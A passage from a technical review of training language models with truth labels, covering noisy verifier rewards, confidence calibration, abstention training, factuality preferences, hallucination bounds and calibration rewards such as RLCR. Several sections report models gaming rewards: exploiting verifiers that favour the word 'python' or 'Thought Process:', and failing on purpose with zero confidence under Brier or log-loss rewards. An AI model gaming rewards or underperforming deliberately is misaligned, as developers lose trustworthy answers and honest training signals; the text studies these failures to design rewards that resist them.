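Gupta and Joshi call errors random if they depend only on whether the answer is right. Theory predicts that a model trained with random errors still learns in the right direction if $J$ is positive, but more slowly than with clean labels. It learns nothing if $J$ is zero and learns to be wrong if $J$ is negative. Experiments support this to a fair extent. In one, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped. False positives also do more harm than false negatives at the same $J$.

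Systematic errors depend on some property of the response, so a model can learn to trigger them. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, a verifier wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python". The trained model got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier. Another model, rewarded by a language model that tended to reward the opening words of an argument, produced only the phrase "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. A low error rate at the start of training offers little protection, because training makes the model produce more of the responses that the verifier wrongly rewards.

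Errors can also be systematic, with the key giving the same wrong answer every time a question comes up. Zhu and Kang trained a Qwen model using its own wrong mathematics answers as the key, after cleaning the set. Accuracy was 8.5–10% lower than with correct labels, and no better than when they rewarded the model only for putting its answer in a box. The model earned about two and a half times as much reward on the wrong labels, because they matched mistakes it already tended to make. Zhu and Kang argue that earlier reports of models learning well from entirely wrong labels relied on sets in which many labels were right.

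Collecting more opinions reduces only random errors. If five raters each err independently on 20% of items, their majority verdict is wrong on about 6%. If all five share a misconception, the majority is wrong on every item that involves it, and their agreement makes the wrong label look reliable. Language models are no more independent as judges than human raters are. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

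### What a model does with a consistent falsehood

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested something close to the idea that a model would reject a shared misconception because the truth fits together better. He generated 5,000 mathematics problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, and trained small models from scratch on text that solved each problem twice, once correctly and once incorrectly. The errors were random in one version of the text, while in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

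The measurement needs some care. If an error can take twelve forms, a model that has learned only the frequencies gives the right answer 50% of the probability and each error about 4%. Compared with any one error, the right answer wins easily, though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore weighed the probability $c$ of the correct solution against the probabilities $e_1, \dots, e_k$ of all the errors that his generator could have produced:

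$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + e_1 + \dots + e_k}$$

A model that merely reproduces frequencies scores 50%. The figures for the false rule use only problems where both solutions have the same length, because models assign higher probability to shorter strings.

| Model size (parameters) | Share of the correct solution against random errors | Share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 46.7% |
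| 12 million | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 49.3% |

The 86-million-parameter model slightly preferred the correct solution to random errors, but the smaller models did not. Their low scores are partly due to the probability they assigned to errors absent from the training text, and on a second set of problems, models with 12 million or more parameters showed the preference. No model, including larger ones of up to 3.08 billion parameters, showed a preference between correct solutions and those that followed the false rule. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones by three to two, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs.

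Krestnikov has no explanation for one exception to this contrast. In a separate experiment, models slightly favored the truth (55.6% to 44.4%) over a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication. He has also withdrawn several claims from the first version of his paper, including that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress. His models are tiny by current standards and learned by predicting text, without any rewards.

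Still, the experiment is relevant to labels that share a misconception, because the model can predict their errors from the question, much like Krestnikov's false rule. Nothing in the labels therefore marks them as wrong. Krestnikov's models saw the correct solution half the time, but if everyone who writes an answer key believes the same falsehood, the key never contains the truth. Adding more labels from the same people makes the problem worse. Only a source that fails in a different way, such as an experiment or a proof, would expose the error.

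### Statements with no clean label

Some statements are too vague to have a single correct label. Two careful people could label "Bristol is a large city" differently without either making a mistake. If a developer makes them choose true or false, their different readings of the sentence enter the data as a factual disagreement. Rewriting the sentence as "Bristol has more than 400,000 inhabitants" solves the problem, but vagueness is harder to fix when it is in the user's question. Zhu and Kang attribute some of the errors in database questions like those in BIRD to ambiguous language.

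A disputed claim may be true or false without anyone yet knowing which. An economist who labels "raising the minimum wage reduces employment" as true is recording a view, and a model trained on that label will learn to state the view as fact. A developer can instead label claims about the evidence, such as what a given study found. With value-laden claims, a developer can similarly label the factual parts but not the value judgements. A fact-checker could in principle check whether banning cars from a city centre would reduce pollution, but not whether cleaner air is worth the inconvenience to drivers.

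Another group consists of statements that a model has no basis for judging. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore use three labels. A statement is true if the model's knowledge sufficiently supports it, false if that knowledge supports its negation, and "neither" if it supports neither. To get clear examples, they made up names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". With only two labels, a developer might mark that sentence false, but would then have to mark its negation true, which would reward a model for confident statements about an invented city. They found a signal for "neither" in the internal activations of 16 open models, distinct from the signals for true and false.

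The third label, "neither", depends on what the model knows rather than on whether the statement is true. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but it would count as "neither" for a model that had never come across Bissau. A truth label would mark a model wrong for agreeing with the sentence, but would not record whether the model had confused two countries or was guessing when it should have abstained.

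## Supervised training on statements and answers marked true or false

A developer can tell whether a model is guessing or firmly mistaken by marking many of its answers to the same question. If the model names the right city in 14 of 20 attempts, the developer can train it to report about 70% confidence on that question. This is supervised training, in which the developer supplies a target for each example and adjusts the model until its output is close to it.

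Truth labels can serve three goals in supervised training:

- **Recognising truth.** The model reads a statement and gives the probability that it is true.
- **Stating confidence.** The model gives the probability that its own answer is right.
- **Writing true text.** The model changes what it writes, by correcting false claims or leaving them out.

A model can achieve one of these goals without achieving the others. A model with perfectly calibrated confidence may still get half of all questions wrong. A model may also write a false sentence that it would rate as unlikely to be true if asked.

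### Training a model to predict its own marks

The basic procedure for training confidence has five steps:

1. Collect questions that have reference answers.
2. Have the model answer each question, often several times with some randomness so that its answers vary.
3. Compare each answer with the reference and mark it 1 if right and 0 if wrong.
4. Run the model on the question again and pass its internal state at the last word, a list of numbers, to a small added layer that turns it into a single confidence.
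5. Adjust the added layer, and usually part of the model too, so that the confidence moves towards the mark.

If the input in step 4 is only the question, the model estimates its chance of success before answering, which helps a developer decide whether it should answer, abstain or search for information. The model can instead be given both the question and an answer, and it then estimates whether that answer is correct. With this input, the same procedure trains it to recognise whether statements from any source are true.

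The training process needs a loss, a number that measures how far the confidences $c_i$ are from the marks $y_i$. The two usual choices are squared error, which is the Brier score used as a training objective, and cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{ce}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" 20 times, giving Canberra 14 times and Sydney 6 times. The added layer's only input is the question, so it gives all 20 answers the same confidence.

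| Confidence | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| 99% | 0.294 | 1.389 |

Both losses are lowest when the model's confidence is 70%, its actual success rate. Squared error never exceeds 1, but cross-entropy grows without limit as the model approaches certainty about something it sometimes gets wrong.

Training can teach a model the right confidence for each question only if the model's internal state differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Otherwise, the model gets the lowest loss by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, which is calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers.

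### From the first experiments to a thousand labels

Two papers from 2022 started this line of work. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues, gave evidence that a model's internal activations and its replies to questions about its answers help predict whether it is right. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, by Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), credits Lin, Hilton and Evans with the other paper, the first to train a model to express reliable confidence in words. Its review of the field explains that training seemed necessary because the probabilities a model assigns to its answers diverge substantially from its accuracy when it answers in its own words, although they match fairly well on multiple-choice questions with suitable prompts.

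In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) argued that prompting alone does not produce good calibration. They fine-tuned models on answers graded right or wrong and found that a thousand examples were enough to outperform the baseline methods. Adding a layer on top of an unchanged model did not perform well, so they also had to adjust the model's internal processing. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which makes this practical for large open models by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added alongside them.

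Kapoor and colleagues also found that many models could estimate other models' uncertainty in addition to their own. Such training therefore probably teaches a model, in part, to judge how hard a question is rather than whether it knows the answer itself. In a user study, the uncertainty estimates influenced how people worked with the model.

### EliCal: consistency first, truth labels second

Ni and colleagues proposed EliCal (Elicitation-Then-Calibration) to reduce the need for labels when training a confidence estimate that works across many subjects. They argued that labels are used both to teach a model to express confidence and to correct the level of that confidence. EliCal does the first without labels.

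In stage one, the model answers each question once by always choosing the most likely next word, then 20 more times with random sampling. The training target is output consistency, the share of the 20 answers that agree with the first one, which requires no reference answer. In stage two, the same model trains further on a small set of questions with reference answers, and the target is the share of the 20 answers that are correct. Both stages use a squared-error loss, LoRA and an added layer that takes only the question as input.

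For example, suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Turkey?" with Istanbul 16 times and Ankara 4 times, and its first answer is also Istanbul. Stage one trains it towards 80% confidence, because 16 of the 20 answers match its first answer. Stage two trains it towards 20%, because only 4 of the 20 are correct. If it currently reports 70%, the squared error is 0.01 against the first target and 0.25 against the second.

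To test the method, Ni and colleagues assembled HonestyBench from ten existing sets of factual questions. Five sets supplied about 568,000 training questions and 38,000 test questions. The other five, which were not used in training, supplied another 33,000 test questions. The researchers used a larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B, to check whether answers agreed with one another and with the reference answer. The table gives average results for Qwen2.5-7B, which answered about 36% of the test questions correctly.

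| Method | Questions with truth labels | AUROC, same five sets | AUROC, five other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words, after ten examples | 0 | 0.689 | 0.711 |
| Consistency of 20 answers, no training | 0 | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| Stage one only | 0 | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Truth labels only | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| EliCal | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Truth labels only | about 560,000 | 0.862 | 0.858 |

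With 1,000 labels, EliCal reached about 98% of the AUROC that training on all the labels achieved. That comparison is somewhat generous, because guessing already scores 0.5. On the five familiar datasets, EliCal achieved about 95% of the improvement over guessing that training on all the labels did. Its ECE there was 0.05, compared with 0.15 for training on the 1,000 labels alone and 0.16 for consistency without training.

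The labels helped most where the model was consistently wrong. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, consistency across 20 answers had an AUROC of only 0.554. EliCal reached 0.821 with its thousand labels.

Calibration by itself was easier to achieve. Thermometer, which rescales the model's probabilities, had an ECE of 0.06 but an AUROC of only 0.595. Ni and colleagues found that methods of this type mostly lowered confidence by similar amounts on every question, which brought average confidence close to the model's accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones.

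Further tests support the two-stage design. Stage one worked about as well with 2 sampled answers per question as with 20, which greatly reduces the computation it needs. Training only the added layer gave worse results than also training LoRA matrices, as Kapoor and colleagues had also found. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test unlike the training questions, training on truth labels alone did worse than EliCal even with all 560,000 labels.

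The result was weaker for Llama3-8B. On the familiar sets, EliCal with 1,000 labels had an AUROC of 0.795, only slightly above the 0.774 of untrained consistency, though it needs one pass over the question instead of 20 sampled answers. Training on all the labels reached 0.833. Ni and colleagues used the familiar test questions to choose which version of each trained model to report, so those figures may be slightly too high. The 1,000 labels were for the second stage only, and the first stage still used all the questions.

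The questions also limit the conclusion, because most came from Wikipedia and each had a known short answer. EliCal reduces the number of truth labels needed, but somebody must still be able to provide a thousand of them for questions similar enough to the ones that matter.

### Training a model to abstain

Estimating a model's confidence does not change its answers. The simplest way to make the answers themselves more truthful is to train the model to decline questions it is likely to get wrong. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) did this in *Alignment for Honesty*, using 8,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. They mainly tested the chat model Llama-2-Chat-13B.

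They had the model answer each question ten times and used the share of right answers to write the training examples. One of their questions asked for the dwarf who is a chief character in *The Lord of the Rings*. The model gave the right answer, Gimli, in three of ten attempts. It also gave Thorin Oakenshield, who comes from a different book. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of turning such a result into training text:

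- **Absolute** trains the model to answer "Gimli" because it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If it had never succeeded, the training text would be an apology and a refusal.
- **Confidence in words** or **in numbers** keeps the same rule but adds a phrase such as "I'm not completely sure about this" or a percentage.
- **Multisample** uses all ten attempts as separate examples, three answering "Gimli" and seven refusing.

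Two rates measure the effect. Prudence is the share of questions the model declines after training, among those that it got wrong or declined before training and still doesn't get right. Over-conservativeness is the share it declines after training, among those it previously got right.

| Training | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| None, but the prompt permits "I don't know" | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
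| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence in numbers | 61.1% | 12.4% | 69.8% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

All four kinds of training raised prudence more than a permissive prompt did, and they lost less accuracy. But all of them also made the model withhold some correct answers. For every 100 test questions, the Multisample model declined about 12 that it had previously answered correctly and avoided at most 18 wrong answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The Absolute method sets a very low bar for answering, one success in ten, so the model learns to answer questions it usually gets wrong. This implies that wrong answers do little harm.

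On questions from a different source, Multisample declined 24.4% of those the model had previously answered correctly, a larger share than on questions from the training source. The models did better on 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, whose answers they could not have known. The version trained to give confidence in numbers declined 87.3% of these, compared with 28.9% for the permissive prompt. Training the models to decline factual questions barely affected other tasks. GPT-4's average rating of the Multisample model's helpfulness fell from 8.62 to 8.56 out of 10.

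Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same 8,000 questions but replaced the refusals with correct answers for the questions it could not answer, about a quarter of the total. On 1,000 new questions that the original model had answered perfectly, this version's accuracy fell to 87.7%, while the models trained to abstain stayed at about 96%. Yang and colleagues suggest that forcing a model to give answers beyond its knowledge may teach it to make things up. A true sentence can therefore be a bad training example if the model lacks the knowledge to support it.

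A related problem is that their method treats a wrong answer as a sign of ignorance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model might instead have learned a false belief, though they think this is less likely for ordinary trivia than for the popular misconceptions in *TruthfulQA*. If the model did hold such a belief, the training would teach it to stay silent on the subject without correcting the belief.

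### Training on pairs ranked by factuality

Refusing to answer suits a question with one short answer, but it suits a long answer less well when only some of its claims are false, for example three of the twenty in a biography. Tian and colleagues trained a model to write more accurate long answers. They automatically scored each answer by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

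They had Llama-1-7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. They scored every text and compared each pair of texts written for the same prompt, preferring the one with the higher score and dropping ties. Ten biographies make 45 pairs and six answers make 15, so the two tasks provided up to 13,320 and 13,500 pairs, respectively.

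They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. If $y_w$ is the preferred text, $y_l$ the other one, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ its starting version, the loss for a pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting version. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls when the more factual text gains probability relative to the less factual text. Developers use the same loss to train on human preferences, and only the source of the preferences differs.

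The resulting 7-billion-parameter model had a 58% lower rate of factual errors in biographies and a 40% lower rate in medical answers than Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences. Tian and colleagues tested it by asking about 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training data.

An error rate can also fall because a model writes less. The training score is the share of claims that are correct, so a biography with three true claims and no false ones scores higher than one with eighteen true claims and two false ones. Tian and colleagues therefore counted correct and incorrect statements separately. Training on the Wikipedia-based scores was the only method they tried that increased the number of correct statements and reduced the number of incorrect ones on both tasks. The other methods either added errors along with correct statements or removed correct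 statements along with errors. Training on the model's own consistency instead of the Wikipedia score came very close to improving both counts but did not.

This is good evidence that truth labels can improve what a model writes and not only its willingness to answer. But the same scoring method produced the preferences and measured the results, so the model could also have learned to write claims that this method tends to accept. The people and conditions all had Wikipedia pages, so the results don't cover obscure subjects, on which models have the least information.

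### Why pretraining produces falsehoods

Some of the errors that these methods try to remove would arise even if all the pretraining text were true. Tian and colleagues give the example of a model asked where Yo-Yo Ma was born. If it always answered "idk, probably Paris?", it would nearly always be right, but its pretraining loss would be very high wherever the text worded the answer differently. Its loss would be much lower if it spread its probability over many wordings and many cities, including wrong ones.

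Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), linking writing true text to recognising it. Their theorem gives a minimum rate of hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently. They published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

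The construction starts by dividing a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. An admission of ignorance counts as valid. The training text contains no errors, and $p(x)$ is the probability of text $x$ in it. The model assigns each text a probability $\hat p(x)$, and its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the total probability it assigns to $E$.

Kalai and colleagues then imagine an "Is-It-Valid" test. Half of its items come from the training distribution and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. The model's probabilities supply the answers, with a text counting as valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$. If $\mathrm{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items this rule classifies wrongly, then

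$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The first correction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The second, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model $\hat p$ and the training distribution $p$ give to the texts above the threshold. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, and it concerns the probabilities of texts, not the confidence a model states.

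The proof treats the two kinds of mistake on the test separately. When the rule accepts an error, that error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, which is twice that share. When the rule rejects valid texts, the training distribution gives those texts twice their weight in the test. The model must give texts below the threshold the same total probability as the training distribution does, to within $\delta$. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, because the model gives each one no more than the threshold of $1/|E|$, so the rest must be on errors.

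For example, suppose the training text always answers questions about birthdays with a date, but never includes one person's birthday. For that person, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gives each one 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The rule rejects every date, so it is wrong on exactly half of the test, and $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then $1 - 2/364$, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

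A model that always replies "I don't know" does just as badly on the test but never states a falsehood. The bound allows this because $\delta$ is 1 for this model, which gives all its probability to a reply that never follows the question in the training text. Pretraining makes such a model unlikely because it tends to bring $\delta$ close to zero. If $\delta$ is not zero, rescaling the probability of all the texts above the threshold by a common factor would reduce the pretraining loss.

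### Facts without a pattern

Birthdays are hard to learn because no rule connects one person's birthday with another's. Kalai and colleagues note in their proof that we can imagine drawing the birthdays missing from the training text at random after training. Nothing the model learned could then help it tell the right date from the wrong ones.

To estimate how often a model will face such questions, they adapted a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new. If $s$ is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text, and $N$ is the number of training examples, then with at least 99% probability

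$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. With 20% of birthdays appearing once and a billion examples, the minimum error rate is about 19% if $\delta$ is zero. With a million examples, the third term alone is 12 points, so the guarantee is much weaker. Kalai and colleagues also describe a learning method whose error rate is close to $s$, so for this idealised case the bound cannot be much higher.

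Truth labels on some questions can make answers to others more accurate only if the subject has some underlying regularity. Birthdays have none, so marking a million of them as right or wrong would not help a model work out another person's birthday. It could teach the model to recognise when a person is unfamiliar and abstain, which is the aim of confidence training and abstention training.

Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably in part because it processes text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted one, but a model can't deduce a person's birthday this way.

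### What the bound does and doesn't explain

The theorem shows that a model whose text probabilities separate valid texts from errors badly must write errors, but good separation doesn't guarantee error-free text. It also applies only to the classifier made from those probabilities. An added layer like the one in EliCal could recognise errors much better, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the model's text would improve as a result.

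Some of Kalai and colleagues' assumptions are idealised. The version of their theorem that includes questions assumes that questions are as common in training as in use. They call this unrealistic, but expect even more errors when it doesn't hold. Their result for arbitrary facts assumes that each fact can be written in only one way. Real training text also contains falsehoods, which they expect to raise error rates further.

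Fabricated references are harder to explain. Models often invent them, even though publications usually appear many times, on authors' websites and in other papers' reference lists, so few should be one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a catalogue of titles. The bound still holds here, but it predicts little about one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments have largely confirmed the relationship between hallucinations, one-off facts and calibration.

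Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's post about work by Kalai and colleagues, argues that it is not, because models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. They attribute the hallucinations that remain after later training largely to tests that reward guessing. Other theorists, including Kleinberg and Mullainathan, have proved that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The two positions are compatible, since the database system avoids falsehoods by answering very few questions.

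## Reinforcement learning with rewards for calibrated confidence

The tests that Kalai and colleagues blame for many hallucinations give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually scores a model the same way. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model does best by guessing every time. Asking it to state its confidence as well doesn't help, because a guess earns the same reward whether the model says it is 5% or 99% confident.

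Developers have changed this reward in two ways. One is to reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. The other is to penalize wrong answers, so that abstaining is sometimes the better choice.

### Why squared error makes candour pay

Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, given what the model has to go on, and the model states confidence $c$. With probability $p$ the squared error is $(1-c)^2$, and otherwise it is $c^2$. The average is

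$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on $c$, and it is zero only when $c = p$. The model therefore gets the lowest average error by stating its true chance of being right, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. The average absolute error, for example, is $p(1-c) + (1-p)c$, which is linear in $c$. At $p = 0.6$, it falls from 0.6 when the model states 0% confidence to 0.4 when it states 100%, so the model does best by claiming certainty.

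The Brier score has a different weakness as the only reward, which is that a model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating 0% confidence. The leftover term, $p(1-p)$, is 0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right but zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) further trained an RLVR-trained model on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to output empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

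### Adding the Brier score to correctness

Damani and colleagues proposed a reward that pays for both accuracy and candour, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

At 60% confidence, a right answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one costs 0.36. Subtracting the average squared error from the average correctness, $p$, gives an average reward of

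$$p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

A model with a 60% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.36 if it reports 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it reports 100%. It can also earn more by finding a better answer. If its chance of being right rises to 70% and it reports 70% confidence, the average reward rises to 0.49. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns nothing, which is less than the average reward for any answer that has some chance of being right and is given with matching confidence.

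This balance depends on which scoring rule the developer subtracts and on its weight. Log loss, the cross-entropy used in supervised training, is also proper, but subtracting it from correctness gives a candid model at $p = 0.5$ an average reward of $0.5 - \ln 2$, or about −0.19. The model would earn more by failing on purpose with zero confidence, which earns 0 in every column of the table. The table gives the average reward for a candid attempt, so a model can gain by failing deliberately wherever the figure is negative.

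| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Brier score only | Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

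Damani and colleagues tested the prediction about log loss on a small artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and unknown odds, and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was never right. With the Brier score in the reward, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. With log loss in the reward, it answered "−1" with zero confidence on nearly every question, which gave it an accuracy of 0 and perfect calibration.

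The same failure did not appear with log loss on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 59.5% with log loss and 62.1% with the Brier score. However, the test questions came with all the paragraphs needed to answer them, so a model that gave up only on harder questions might have gone unnoticed.

### What RLCR achieved

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question required information from two particular paragraphs. The researchers supplied both paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so low confidence was often reasonable. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Training compared 32 attempts at each question.

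The table compares the result with RLVR and with an alternative that needs more compute, in which a second model of the same size learns to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right. The last three columns show averages over six other sets of questions on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, six other sets | AUROC | ECE |
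|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR and a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After RLVR, the model stated at least 90% confidence in almost every answer, and its stated confidence was no better than chance for identifying the wrong ones. RLCR nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point.

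On the other six sets, RLCR had less than half the calibration error of RLVR, but its gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still large. The reward corrects confidence only on the questions used in training. When the model gave several incompatible answers to an unfamiliar question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

Averaging over several datasets can also make a badly calibrated model look better than it is. The RLVR model stated 85–100% confidence on every dataset, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where every method answered about 90% of questions correctly.

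Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, and a smaller part came from the written analysis of possible mistakes. When the researchers asked the RLVR model for such an analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the RLVR model's.

RLCR's advantage was smaller in mathematics. It cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the second confidence model matched its ECE and had a better AUROC (0.78 compared with 0.67). A version first trained to imitate 500 examples of careful self-criticism also reached an AUROC of 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for RLVR. The researchers read its outputs and found that it often worked out the right answer but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line instruction not to do this raised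 accuracy to 49.8%.

Later comparisons found that RLCR reduces accuracy more than the HotpotQA result suggests. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained models on mathematics and measured a loss of 2 points relative to RLVR for Qwen2.5-7B and 7 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found losses of 2 to 3 points for Qwen3-8B in mathematics and programming. The derivation above shows only that the best possible policy gives up no accuracy, and a training run of limited length may not reach that policy.

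### Which rewards a model cannot game

Changing the weight on the Brier score from one to two is enough to make deliberate failure pay, so developers need a general test. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, provided one. They describe any reward of this kind by two functions: $f(c)$ is what a right answer earns at confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ is what a wrong answer earns. They call a pair "non-hackable" if it has three properties:

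- Higher confidence earns more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong.
- For every chance of success, the model maximises its average reward by stating that chance.
- The average reward for a candid model rises with its chance of success.

Tan and colleagues proved a theorem that reduces these properties to a simple check, and most of the proof is short. A model with chance $p$ that states $c$ earns $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$ on average. If this is highest at $c = p$, its slope there must be zero, so $p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p) = 0$. Rearranging gives the first condition, which is that a single function $h$ must satisfy

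$$h(c) = \frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c}$$

The second condition is that $h$ is never positive. Since $c - 1$ is negative and $c$ is positive, this makes $f$ rise and $g$ fall.

For the third, a candid model earns $c f(c) + (1-c) g(c)$ on average. The slope of this average is $f(c) - g(c)$ because of the first condition. Greater skill therefore raises the average reward as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence. The gap between the two rewards is smallest at the lowest confidence, so it is enough to check that $f \ge g$ as $c$ approaches zero.

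These conditions are necessary and sufficient for a weak version of the three properties that allows ties. Rewarding correctness alone satisfies this version because it never rewards failure, but it leaves ties because the reward does not depend on the stated confidence. If $h$ is always negative, there are no ties.

For RLCR, $h$ is −2 everywhere and both functions equal 0 at zero confidence, so RLCR only just passes. With any greater weight on the Brier score, a right answer at zero confidence would earn less than a wrong one. Log loss fails because $f$ falls without limit as confidence approaches zero, and no fixed bonus for correctness can offset this.

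Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards. The table shows accuracy on the easiest and hardest questions in their version of HotpotQA, which has paragraphs removed, and on the easiest problems in the mathematics dataset DeepMath-103K.

| Reward | If right | If wrong | Can a model game it? | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | No | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
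| Brier score only | $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Log loss only | $\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness minus log loss | $1+\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | Yes | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0% |
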